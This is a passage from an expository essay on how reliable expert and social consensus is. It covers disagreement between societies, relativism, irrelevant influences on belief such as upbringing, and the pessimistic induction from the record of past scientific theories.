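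Less specific beliefs also tend to last longer. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, and no later measurement has cast doubt on that. Birge's claim to know the speed to within 4 kilometres per second lasted less than ten years.

Experts also judge their own uncertainty better in some fields than in others. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically falls outside it 20 to 45 per cent of the time, and that experts are often overconfident in this way too. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Financial analysts also find out fairly soon how much companies earned, yet they have greatly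 overestimated how fast earnings would grow.

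## What does it prove that other times and places believe otherwise?

A failed trial or a better measurement can show that an expert opinion was wrong. Most disagreements between countries or centuries have not been tested this way, but they still prove something, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### Counting the errors

Suppose two societies have consensus answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions and contradict each other on 20 of them. One society must be wrong on each of those 20, so there are 20 errors to divide between them. On the other 80 questions they agree, and any mistake there is one that both have made. If *d* is the share of questions on which they disagree, and *c* is the share on which they agree but are both wrong, then:

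error rate of A + error rate of B = *d* + 2*c*

Since *c* can't be less than zero, the two error rates add up to at least *d*, and their average is at least half of *d*. Here *d* is 20 per cent, so the average error is at least 10 per cent. We can work this out without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

We can't tell from this calculation which society is wrong, and their agreement on the remaining 80 questions doesn't show that they are right about those. The average error could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if both are right about all 80, to 90 per cent, if both are wrong about all of them. Scholars in medieval Paris and Baghdad, for example, agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, partly because both had learned it from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy.

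The result also depends on which questions we count. Travellers, like pollsters, focus on disputed matters and rarely report shared beliefs, such as that fire burns, so their reports would give a much higher *d* than a random sample of everything the two societies believe.

The error rate of consensus beliefs also depends on how the question is asked. If ten societies each have a different religion, and each religion says that the other nine are false, at most one society is right about which religion is true, so at least 90 per cent are wrong. If each society is instead asked ten yes-or-no questions, one about whether each religion is true, it answers yes once and no nine times. If none of the religions is true, each society makes one mistake in ten. If one is true, its followers make no mistakes and every other society makes two, for an average error rate of 18 per cent. The same beliefs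 therefore have an error rate of at least 90 per cent on the first question and at most 18 per cent on the other ten.

### Could every consensus be true for its own group?

The arithmetic assumes that when two societies contradict each other, one of them is wrong. Cultural relativists deny this. On the simplest version of their view, a claim is true for a society if that society's consensus accepts it, so no consensus could be wrong and every society would have a reliability of 1. According to the philosophy paper *Interworld Disagreement*, writers from Montaigne to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie have cited deep disagreement about morals and religion as evidence that these subjects are not objective, or that truth about them is relative.

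Relativism fails as an account of factual claims. In 1954, fewer than half of Americans thought that smoking caused lung cancer, but it still killed smokers. Relativism also has trouble when applied to itself, as Plato argued against the Greek thinker Protagoras. If a society's consensus is that truth is not relative, then relativism is false for that society. A relativist can accept this, but then can't tell the society it is mistaken.

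Relativism about morality is more plausible. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they answered that no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, as the Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Nobody can settle this dispute by observation, the way a surveyor can settle the course of a river.

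Relativists can also point to rules that are plainly local. Driving on the left is right in Japan and wrong in France, and neither country is mistaken. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict argued in 1934 that morality in general is like this, and called it a convenient term for socially approved habits. If she was right, we would expect people's moral opinions to follow their upbringing.

The variety of moral opinion doesn't by itself favour relativism. Mackie considered the same variety and concluded that ordinary moral claims are all false, because there are no objective values for them to describe. Someone who believes in moral truth can say that some societies are wrong. The Greeks and the Callatiae may also have agreed that children should honour their dead parents, and differed only over how to do it.

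Relativism also has the awkward consequence that a reformer who calls a generally accepted practice wrong is saying something false, because on this view "wrong" means "condemned by our society". The few Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have been mistaken, and their opinion would have become true decades later, once enough people shared it. It is also unclear whose consensus counts, since most non-white Americans approved of these marriages long before most white Americans did.

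Relativists can reply that a society's moral code includes principles as well as verdicts. Many Americans who disapproved of these marriages also said that all men were created equal, so a reformer could argue, as real reformers often do, that the majority had misapplied its own principle. But relativists who reply this way give up the claim that a consensus is always correct, because the majority's verdict can be false by the majority's own standards. The reply also doesn't help a reformer in a society whose principles are consistently cruel. A relativist might say that this reformer is proposing a new rule, which can't be true or false, but most reformers think they were right before anyone agreed with them.

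Critics also object that relativism makes it impossible for societies to disagree. If one society says polygamy is permissible, meaning that its own code allows it, and another says polygamy is wrong, meaning that its own code forbids it, both are right. They don't contradict each other, just as Montaigne's Brazilians and Frenchmen didn't when they said how they liked their drinks.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who defended a form of relativism in 1975, compared moral judgements to the judgement that something is large, which makes sense only in relation to other things. A large mouse, for example, is a small animal. On this view, people who think they are contradicting each other about polygamy may not have noticed that they are using different standards. Relativists can add that people may conflict without contradicting each other. If two friends want to eat together, one at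 a Thai restaurant and the other at an Italian one, they can't both have their way, even though neither has said anything false.

This relativist account explains why societies quarrel, but it treats a moral quarrel as a clash of wishes. People in such quarrels usually believe that one side is mistaken and that good reasons could show this. Relativists have to say that these people are wrong about that. Some people accept relativism anyway because it seems to support tolerance, but it does so only in societies that already approve of tolerance.

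The counting argument therefore applies to factual claims, but it applies to moral claims only if their truth doesn't vary between societies, which philosophers still dispute.

### The accident of birth

Many people feel the force of disagreement when they think about their own beliefs. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, such as "some bachelors own cats". Cohen concluded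 that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him, because going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's story to introduce the general problem of *irrelevant influences*, which affect a person's belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. Many causes of belief do bear on its truth. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

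The worry is older than Cohen. The Greek poet Xenophanes remarked some 2,500 years ago that the Ethiopians said their gods had snub noses and black skin, while the Thracians said theirs had blue eyes and red hair. Mill raised the same worry about religion in London and Peking. In its crudest form, the argument is that you would have believed something else if you had been born elsewhere, so you don't know that your belief is true.

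A person can know something even if he would not have believed it had he been born elsewhere. Bogardus (2013), in *The Problem of Contingency for Religious Belief*, reports an example from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who believes that he was born in Michigan. If he had been born in Madagascar, he would not have believed this, but he still knows where he was born. In that case he would have asked his parents and learned the truth too. The worrying cases are those in which the same way of forming beliefs would have led the person to a belief he now thinks is false.

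Bogardus goes on to construct the strongest version of the argument he can. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If you had been born at another time or place, and had formed your beliefs in the same way, you might easily have come to believe something different.
2. Many people who were born elsewhere, and who did form their beliefs in that way, do believe something different.
3. It is unclear whether you are in a better position to judge than they are, or than you would have been in their place.
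4. So you don't know that your belief is true.

For many beliefs, the first two premises are hard to deny, though people sometimes exaggerate them. The British philosopher of religion John Hick thought that birth determined a person's religion in about 99 per cent of cases, and Bogardus points out that such a claim needs data. The argument usually succeeds or fails on the third premise. Bogardus credits Nathan Ballantyne, who wrote the 2013 chapter *The Problem of Historical Variability*, with helping to develop the idea behind this premise. A sceptic only has to show that nobody can tell whether we or foreigners are better placed to find the truth, not that both are equally well placed, which would be very difficult to prove.

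### Is this only disagreement?

White argues that irrelevant influences add nothing to the ordinary problem of disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers who know the same arguments think he is wrong. As Vavova describes it, White tests this claim by imagining a Harvard with no graduate students, where Cohen has good reason to think that any students would reject the distinction. White agrees that this should still shake Cohen's confidence, but thinks that any good explanation of why depends on disagreement. Perhaps the students would be following their professors, who really do disagree with Cohen.

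Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, similarly argues that if our unease about the accidental origins of a belief gives us a reason to doubt it, the reason comes from disagreement. However, nobody actually disagrees with some of the beliefs that cause this unease. According to Vavova, Mogensen replies that disagreement can be missing for arbitrary reasons. If a flood destroyed every country whose people disagreed with yours, your opinions would be no better supported than before.

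Vavova accepts that disagreement of this kind can give us reason to doubt our beliefs, but denies that it explains every such reason. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole world, anyone who found out would have reason to doubt what they had been made to believe, even though nobody disagreed with it. Defenders of White's view could answer that people would have disagreed if the dictator had left them alone. But someone could disagree with nearly any belief we hold, so if possible disagreement were enough reason for doubt, we would have to doubt nearly everything. Vavova thinks the real worry is that our beliefs may not have been formed reliably. Disagreement is one sign of this, and an irrelevant influence is another.

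The two usually occur together when we compare countries or centuries, so the dispute matters most for a consensus that has no opponents. If only actual disagreement counted, a belief would become safe once everyone on Earth shared it. On Vavova's view, and on Mogensen's too if the opponents are missing for arbitrary reasons, people would still have to ask how they all came to hold it.

The reasons people believe something also affect how much their numbers count as evidence. If Oxford students copied their tutors, their agreement adds as little support as that of the farmers who copied their neighbours.

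### Evidence that you are mistaken

Every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so such an influence can't always make a belief irrational to keep. Vavova tries to separate the harmless influences from the harmful ones, starting with an imaginary experiment. You watch a video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You conclude that they do, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data as favourable, but they won't tell you which half you were in.

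You can't dismiss the letter by arguing that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to see the ordinary video. That argument relies on the very belief in question. The experimenter, however, can reasonably think she was lucky not to be primed. Someone might have primed her too, but she has no evidence of it, while you have evidence of a one-in-two chance that you were primed.

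How much confidence you should lose depends on the details. Suppose that people who see the ordinary video read the data correctly nine times in ten, while people who see the hidden cues always conclude that the therapy works. Imagine 100 participants who receive data on a therapy that works and 100 who receive data on one that doesn't, with half of each group seeing the hidden cues. In the first group, 50 + 45 = 95 people conclude that the therapy works. In the second, 50 + 5 = 55 do. Of the 150 people who share your belief, 95 are right, or about 63 per cent. Without the hidden cues, 90 per cent would have been right. So the letter should make you much less confident, but you still have some reason to think the therapy works.

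Vavova's principle is that you must revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it. Under a stricter principle, you would have to revise whenever you lack an independent reason to think you are right. Vavova rejects this because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once. For example, we have no independent proof that we are not brains in vats.

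By this test Cohen should lose confidence. Setting aside his views on the distinction, he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If the dispute has a right answer, one of the schools was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have more reason to stay confident if, in Vavova's hypothetical example, he had learned that Harvard's teachers were so charismatic that their students believed whatever they heard, while Oxford's were dull.

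When two societies give opposite answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, exactly half of their combined answers are right. Someone with no independent reason to think their own society is the better judge should therefore expect it to be right on about half of the questions.

Vavova's principle requires little revision from people whose whole outlook depends on the doubtful belief. She imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge with, so the principle never requires him to revise. Vavova thinks this is correct, because a person who can take nothing for granted can't weigh evidence. But it means that the more thoroughly someone's upbringing has shaped their thinking, the less revision the principle can require.

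### Keeping the belief

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that people can often reasonably keep such beliefs. The argument depends on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one conclusion rational. Palaeontologists who have read the same research have disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call everyone on the losing side irrational. Schoenfield explains such cases by differences in people's standards for weighing evidence. For example, one person might care more about a theory's simplicity, and another about how much it explains.

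Schoenfield then asks what is worrying about an irrelevant influence. Suppose you solve a logic problem, then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to spike your coffee with a drug that makes people reason badly. You should be less sure of your answer. The reason could be that your belief may be irrational, or that it may be false. In this case you have both worries, but if permissivism is true, you can have one without the other.

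Suppose a woman who grew up in a religious community has thought hard about the arguments for God's existence and finds them convincing. She learns that if she had grown up elsewhere, the same evidence would have made her an atheist. Schoenfield assumes that belief and atheism are both rational responses to this evidence. On that assumption, either upbringing would have given her a rational belief, so she has no reason to worry about being irrational. She should lose confidence only if we must give up any belief that we can't expect to be true without relying on the reasoning that led us to it.

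Schoenfield rejects that demand because it would rule out too much. A perfectly rational man alone in a cave, with no community to influence him, might conclude that God exists while knowing that someone else could rationally conclude the opposite. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting his conclusion to be the true one. Under the demand, he would have to give up his belief, even though nothing irrelevant has influenced him. So the demand can't explain what is special about irrelevant influences, and anyone who accepts permissivism must reject it.

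Schoenfield is less sure that Cohen may keep his belief. Cohen already had settled standards of reasoning when he arrived at Oxford, and what he learned there may have conflicted with them. A belief from early childhood is more likely to fit the rest of what a person thinks, because their other beliefs developed around it. This may be a good reason to call the childhood belief more rational, but it is a poor reason to call it more reliable, since a false belief can shape a child's other opinions as easily as a true one.

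Schoenfield's view also has an odd consequence. Suppose a student who has no opinion about the distinction knows that studying at Oxford would lead her to accept it and studying at Harvard would lead her to reject it, rationally in both cases. It would be absurd for her to start believing in the distinction as soon as Oxford admits her. Yet on Schoenfield's view she may believe in it after she has studied there, even if she remembers all this. Schoenfield's explanation is that the student's standards will have changed by then, and that people needn't defer to a future self who weighs evidence differently.

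Some philosophers reject permissivism. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (2023), Horowitz and Dogramaci argue against their co-author Schoenfield that a rational person's total evidence always settles what that person should believe. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* adds that permissivism is less plausible when a dispute has three or more sides, as many in philosophy do. It also notes that people in these disputes want to know which view is true, as well as whether their opponents have reasoned properly.

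That last point limits what we can learn about mainstream opinion from Schoenfield's argument. Even if believers and atheists are all perfectly rational, they can't all be right about whether God exists. Similarly, a society can be entitled to its consensus beliefs even if those beliefs are unreliable.

### Chemistry and religion

A woman raised in Spain might be taught at school that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. If she had been born in the Middle Ages, she might have been taught that water was an element. Another might be taught at home and in church that Jesus rose from the dead. If she had been born to a devout Muslim family in Pakistan, she would probably have been taught that Jesus was a prophet who did not die on the cross. Where and when the women were born was not their choice, and it has no bearing on whether water contains hydrogen or whether anyone rose from the dead.

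Bogardus replies on behalf of religious believers that this kind of luck can be harmless. In his example, set in 1515, Copernicus privately shows an elderly friend his evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the friend had lived anywhere else in Europe, he would have trusted other experts and believed the opposite. The friend was lucky to receive the evidence, but once he had it, it was no accident that he believed the truth.

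The chemistry student is in much the same position. A medieval student would have lacked her evidence, since nobody then had separated water into two gases. If the chemistry student passes an electric current through water, she will collect about twice as much hydrogen as oxygen, and so will a student in Pakistan. Where she was born affected whether she learned any chemistry, but schools in Spain, Pakistan and Japan all teach the same formula for water. She therefore has a good answer to the third premise. She can explain, without assuming that her formula is right, why she is better placed than people who never studied the question.

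Agreement between schools would not be enough on its own to show that they are right, because they could all have copied the same mistake, as those in Paris and Baghdad copied Ptolemy's. Most students also take their teachers' word for nearly everything. Agreement about chemistry is more trustworthy because chemists in every country can run the experiments, and factories that relied on wrong formulas would often make the wrong products.

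The disagreement between the Christian and her Muslim counterpart is more troubling. Both rely on their parents, their scriptures and the people around them, and each could describe the other's reasons in almost the same words as her own. No experiment supports one belief over the other. The Christian may say that her tradition comes from God, so she was fortunate to be born into it. This could be true, but the Muslim can say the same, and Vavova's principle rules out this reply for the same reason it rules out the puppy owner's reply to the experimenters.

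Bogardus's Copernicus case doesn't remove this difficulty, because there we know from the outset that the evidence was good, while the Christian is trying to find out whether hers is. She is more like someone who has met several astronomers with different theories, each vouching for his own.

Bogardus also replies that the argument threatens only people who have never reflected on their religion. Hick, who used the argument against particular religions, believed that the major religions are all responses to the same reality. Plantinga objected that Hick would probably not have believed this if he had been born in Madagascar. Hick answered that nobody had raised him to believe it. Bogardus says that if reflection excuses Hick, it must also excuse every Christian or Muslim who has thought seriously about the matter. If it doesn't, the argument undermines Hick's view too, and perhaps even the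 belief that the argument is sound.

This is fair to Hick, but reflection is a weak excuse for anyone. Cohen and his counterparts at Harvard had reflected on the analytic/synthetic distinction for years and still agreed with their teachers. Reflection helps only if it makes people's conclusions depend less on where they started, which researchers could study. If the arguments for the Resurrection convinced about as many people raised as Muslims or atheists as people raised as Christians, that would be a reason to trust them that didn't depend on a Christian childhood. The same test applies to an atheist whose parents were atheists.

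The argument is also stronger against some religious beliefs than others. If a Spanish Christian had been born to Muslims in Pakistan, she would probably still have believed in one God who created the world, though she would have rejected the Resurrection. If she had grown up among atheists in Prague, she might not have believed in God.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is troubling but doesn't justify abandoning it. Yarandi argues that this discovery can still give a person a practical reason to act. The Christian might, for example, read what thoughtful Muslims have written about Jesus.

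Opinions on scientific subjects are not automatically reliable. In *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, McKenna discusses psychological research suggesting that cultural background drives people's attitudes to politically contentious science, such as global warming. Thermometer readings are an independent check on whether the climate is warming, but they don't make a person's opinion more reliable if they took it from the neighbours and would have ignored the readings had the neighbours thought otherwise.

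The chemistry student's defence is also weaker against other centuries than against other countries. A student in Paris in 1770 would have learned that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Chemists in much of Europe taught this, and they too could point to experiments and to furnaces that turned ore into metal.

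## Does a record of past error count against present science?

The phlogiston chemists of 1770 were wrong about burning, but their theory worked well for its time. Philosophers of science argue from such cases that, because most successful past theories turned out to be false, successful present theories are probably false too. This argument is called the *pessimistic induction*.

The argument threatens *scientific realism*, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can see. Realists usually defend this view by pointing to how successful those theories are. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, a theory of light and matter that predicts an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. Realists say it would be a miracle if a theory that was badly wrong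 about electrons could do that.

People cited past errors to question the science of their day long before the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a public quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over the "bankruptcy of science". The novelist Leo Tolstoy joined in, arguing that later generations would look on some of the science of his day as his own looked on medieval scholasticism, and that nobody had a right to assume the nineteenth century was an exception.

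### Successful and false

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He counted a theory as successful if it had explained a wide range of facts and led to predictions that came true. He then listed a dozen once-successful theories about things that, as far as we know, never existed, such as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, the fluid that many chemists took heat to be.

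Few people would compare the evidence for the humours with the evidence for a modern theory. The strongest example on the list is the ether, the invisible medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This was a startling prediction, but experimenters found the spot. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Physicists gave it up in the early twentieth century, after Einstein showed that they could do without it.

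Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central objects we still believe in, one could find six successful theories whose central objects we no longer believe in. If so, about 86 per cent of these theories were badly wrong. But he introduced the figure with "I daresay" and did not count the theories, and philosophers don't agree on what counts as one theory.

Some realists reply that they defend only the mature sciences. Laudan objects that they tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes their claim true by definition. The restriction also doesn't exclude the ether as a counterexample, since physics is as mature as any science.

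Saatsi (2005) argues in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that a critic can consistently use present theories to judge past ones false and still doubt the present ones. The critic adopts the realists' assumption that success is a reliable sign of truth only to see where it leads. If the assumption holds, most of today's successful theories are true, and older theories that conflict with them are false. But many of those older theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth.

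The record of past error takes away a reason for believing present theories, but it does not show that they are false. To conclude that they are probably false, we would also have to assume that they resemble past theories in every way that matters, and that we have no better sign of truth than a theory's success.

A long record of failure may also be a poor guide to what will happen to a particular theory. Saatsi borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which a company's ten-member board has changed membership 240 times in ten years. All the changes could have been to one seat while the other nine directors served the whole time, so the total doesn't show that a new director is likely to be out within months. Most changes of theory may likewise have happened in a few unstable fields.

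### Theories nobody had thought of

The American philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted attention from theories to the people who invent them. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This method can find the true theory only if they have thought of it, and in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later won.

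Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to offspring. The German biologist August Weismann later argued that a growing embryo divides its hereditary material among its cells, so that a muscle cell keeps only the part that makes muscle. He does not seem to have considered that nearly every cell might keep the full set and use only some of it, as biologists now believe.

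Realists can answer Laudan by arguing that today's theories are more successful than the old ones. This works less well against Kyle Stanford, because better evidence for a theory doesn't show that scientists have become better at imagining alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the different reply that if new theories keep much of the old ones, they are not radical rivals, and failing to think of them does less harm to the realist's case.

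The problem of unconceived alternatives is also more serious for some beliefs than for others. A theory that nobody has imagined may one day replace present ideas about what matter is ultimately made of. It is much harder to see how a new theory could show that Europe and North America are not moving apart. Satellites now measure the movement, so the belief no longer depends on ruling out every other explanation for matching fossils and coastlines.

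### The parts that survived

Many realists admit that past theories, taken as a whole, were false. *Selective realists* argue that the parts responsible for a theory's success were roughly true, and that later theories kept them. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré made a similar point in 1900, noting that physicists had kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects when they replaced his theory with Maxwell's, although they now interpreted the equations differently. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed the modern version in the 1990s. Psillos argued that the caloric theory's successful predictions did not depend on its claim that heat is a material substance.

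Kyle Stanford objects that hindsight guarantees this result. We use our own theory to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two judgments naturally agree.

Psillos replies that we can often identify what produced a theory's success without using the theory that replaced it. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. Newton's law of gravity, applied to the pull of the other planets, accounts for 531 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Before Einstein proposed a replacement, astronomers could see that this success came from Newton's law, and Einstein insisted that his own theory should yield that law as an approximation.

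This reply works well for Newton, but anyone deciding what to believe now has to identify the parts of current theories that will last before the next theory arrives. Maxwell would presumably have expected the ether to last. Five years before Einstein's first paper on relativity, Poincaré did better by trusting the equations rather than the pictures of hidden things behind them. But the same caution would have ruled out atoms, which many scientists of the time rejected. Experiments by the French physicist Jean Perrin soon convinced leading doubters that atoms exist.

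Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science, has proposed a more exact rule. When scientists derive a prediction from an assumption, we should ask whether a weaker assumption contained in it would have been enough. If so, the successful prediction supports only the weaker assumption. For instance, predicting the bright spot in the shadow requires assuming that light behaves like a wave, but not that the wave travels through a medium.

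A physicist could have applied this rule in 1850. But a still weaker assumption is often available, and Vickers worries that in the end only the mathematics may deserve belief. Other philosophers have looked for successes that the rule can't explain. Dana Tulodziecki suggests one from the nineteenth-century theory that miasma, or foul air, caused disease.

### How common are true theories?

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that success can be a good sign of truth even if many successful theories of the past were false. If 100 of 1,000 past theories were true, and 95 per cent of true theories succeeded but only 10 per cent of false ones did, then 95 true theories and 90 false ones succeeded. Almost half of the successful theories were false, although a true theory was nine and a half times as likely to succeed as a false one.

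Doctors face the same problem when they test for a rare disease. In Magnus and Callender's example, 1 person in 1,000 is infected, and the test always detects the infection but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 test positive, and only one of them is infected. People who judge a positive result without considering how common the disease is commit the *base-rate fallacy*.

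If 600 of 1,000 theories today are true, and the success rates are the same as before, then 570 true theories and 40 false ones succeed. About 93 per cent of the successful theories are true, compared with 51 per cent in the past. So the pessimist can't infer the present figure from the past one alone.

Most of this improvement comes from the assumption that 600 theories are true, and without it the figures look much worse. In Lewis's own example, 5 of 125 theories are true, one in five true theories fails, and one in five false theories succeeds. Four true theories and 24 false ones therefore succeed, which is Laudan's ratio of six to one. Wray (2013), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, points out that a successful theory in this example is still probably false. Success raises its chance of being true from one in 25 to one in seven. If one theory in ten were true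 and both error rates were only one in ten, half of the successful theories would still be false.

To support the assumption about today, Lewis's realist holds that successful theories used to be rare and are now common. In the worked example, 185 of the past theories and 610 of the present ones are successful. If the success rates for true and false theories have stayed constant, only a larger share of true theories could explain such a rise.

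But someone would have to count the failures as well as the successes, and Saatsi doubts that this is possible. Should the total include every proposal in every journal, or only those by eminent scientists? He also does not believe that most current theories are successful, and he thinks a glance through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* would persuade anyone that they are not.

Magnus and Callender argue that if we have independent grounds for thinking that many present theories are true, we don't need the argument from success, and if we don't, we are assuming what we set out to prove. Doctors can estimate how common an infection is because infected patients eventually develop symptoms, but there is no comparable sign that a theory is true. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, also concludes that a purely probabilistic version of the realists' argument is unlikely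 to succeed. Pessimists have the same problem, since they don't know the base rate of true theories today either.

Stricter tests can also produce a high figure. Suppose that still only 100 theories in 1,000 are true, but that tests now let through 1 per cent of the false ones instead of 10. Then 95 true theories and 9 false ones succeed, so 91 per cent of the successful theories are true. This assumption is easier to examine, because we can compare the instruments and methods of different periods without first deciding which theories are true, but we still have to guess how far the error rate has fallen.

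### Is present science a special case?

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argues that pessimists have looked at the wrong period. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. If it doubles steadily every 20 years, half of all articles ever published appeared in the last 20 years and three-quarters in the last 40.

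By this measure, at least 95 per cent of all scientific work dates from 1915 or later, and at least 80 per cent from 1950 or later. Baker and Powell's *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (2024) gives an even faster rate of growth, a doubling every 10 to 15 years since 1900. Yet scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5 per cent of the work.

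Fahrbach finds almost no changes among the most successful theories over the last 50 to 80 years. His examples of stable theories include evolution, the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease, and the existence of billions of galaxies. He accepts that pessimism may be justified in less successful fields such as clinical studies, where reversals are common.

The argument works only if more articles mean better-tested theories, and Fahrbach admits that he has yet to show this. Basic results may come quickly, while later ones take far more work. Physics World reports an analysis in which one measure of knowledge grew at a steady pace while publications grew much faster. If knowledge had grown by the same amount every year since 1700, only about a third of it would date from after 1915.

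According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wray has also objected that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If articles double every 20 years, then in any year seven-eighths of all science is less than 60 years old. A physicist in 1890 could have used this to conclude that the ether theory would not be overturned. The encyclopedia replies that scientists in different periods are not equally entitled to such confidence, since Einstein's theory of gravity has far better support than the crystal spheres had. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the evidence for Einstein's theory rather than on the growth of publishing.

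Carnegie Mellon University's *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows* describes some research evidence that core concepts, such as vaccination, become more stable as a field develops. The researchers connect this stability with a decline in disruptive innovation. So the ideas may last because they are right, or because fewer people now challenge them.

Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan's list is not a random sample. Theories chosen because they failed can't be used to estimate how often theories fail. In 2013 Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of them, had abandoned 15 per cent and were debating 12 per cent.

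His complaint about the list is sound, but his own sample can't show that most theories are true. It measures how many theories scientists accept today, and the dispute is about whether we should trust their acceptance. A sample from a textbook of 1850 would also have contained mostly theories that scientists accepted in 1850. To test how well theories last, someone would have to draw a random sample of theories from old textbooks and see what became of each one, as Neuman and colleagues did with cardiology guidelines.

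### A rule for people outside science

Magnus and Callender sympathise with philosophers who want to stop arguing about science as a whole. To find out whether atoms exist, these philosophers would look at the specific evidence, such as Perrin's experiments. This is good advice for people who can judge such evidence, but most of us can't.

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers offers non-specialists a rule for recognising future-proof claims, meaning those that will last as long as science does. He thinks we can recognise such a claim when at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a fact, provided that their community is large, international and diverse. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish, that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. He argues that no claim that met these conditions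 has ever been overturned, and advises against trying to assess the scientific evidence directly.

The rule correctly excludes some earlier failures. It excludes American geologists' rejection of continental drift, because many geologists abroad disagreed. It also excludes Lysenko's biology, which prevailed in one country, where its opponents were threatened. The examples are also more modest than most of the theories that philosophers argue about. Physicists have changed their minds several times about the inside of the atom, but throughout they have agreed that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms.

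The perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hardly anyone polled scientists in the past, so Vickers has to estimate how many agreed. Large and diverse international scientific communities are also fairly recent, and many of the claims they accept have had only a few decades to be proved wrong.

The conditions can also be used to excuse failures, as earlier realists used the word "mature". Nearly all chemists in the late nineteenth century would probably have called it a fact that matter can be neither created nor destroyed, yet physicists now know that matter can turn into energy. Vickers could answer that the chemists of 1890 were too few or too alike, or that the old law is still almost exactly true of chemical reactions. But if such an answer is always available after a failure, the lack of counterexamples proves little. Diversity, which is also one of the philosopher Boaz Miller's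 conditions for trusting a consensus, is especially easy to dispute in hindsight.

Vickers has since tried to measure agreement. In June 2023 he and his colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to a single statement, that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third of them, 6,807, answered. Whether agreement reaches a threshold as high as 95 per cent can depend on the people who don't reply. If 95 per cent of those who answered a survey like this agreed, but only 90 per cent of the others did, overall agreement would be about 92 per cent.

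In 2024 the researchers asked astrobiologists whether at least basic life is likely to exist beyond Earth. Of the 521 who answered, about 87 per cent agreed, fewer than 2 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. That is below Vickers's threshold, but leaving out the neutral answers would raise agreement to about 98 per cent, even though none of the astrobiologists could settle the question by observation.

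## Is change in moral opinion progress or only change?

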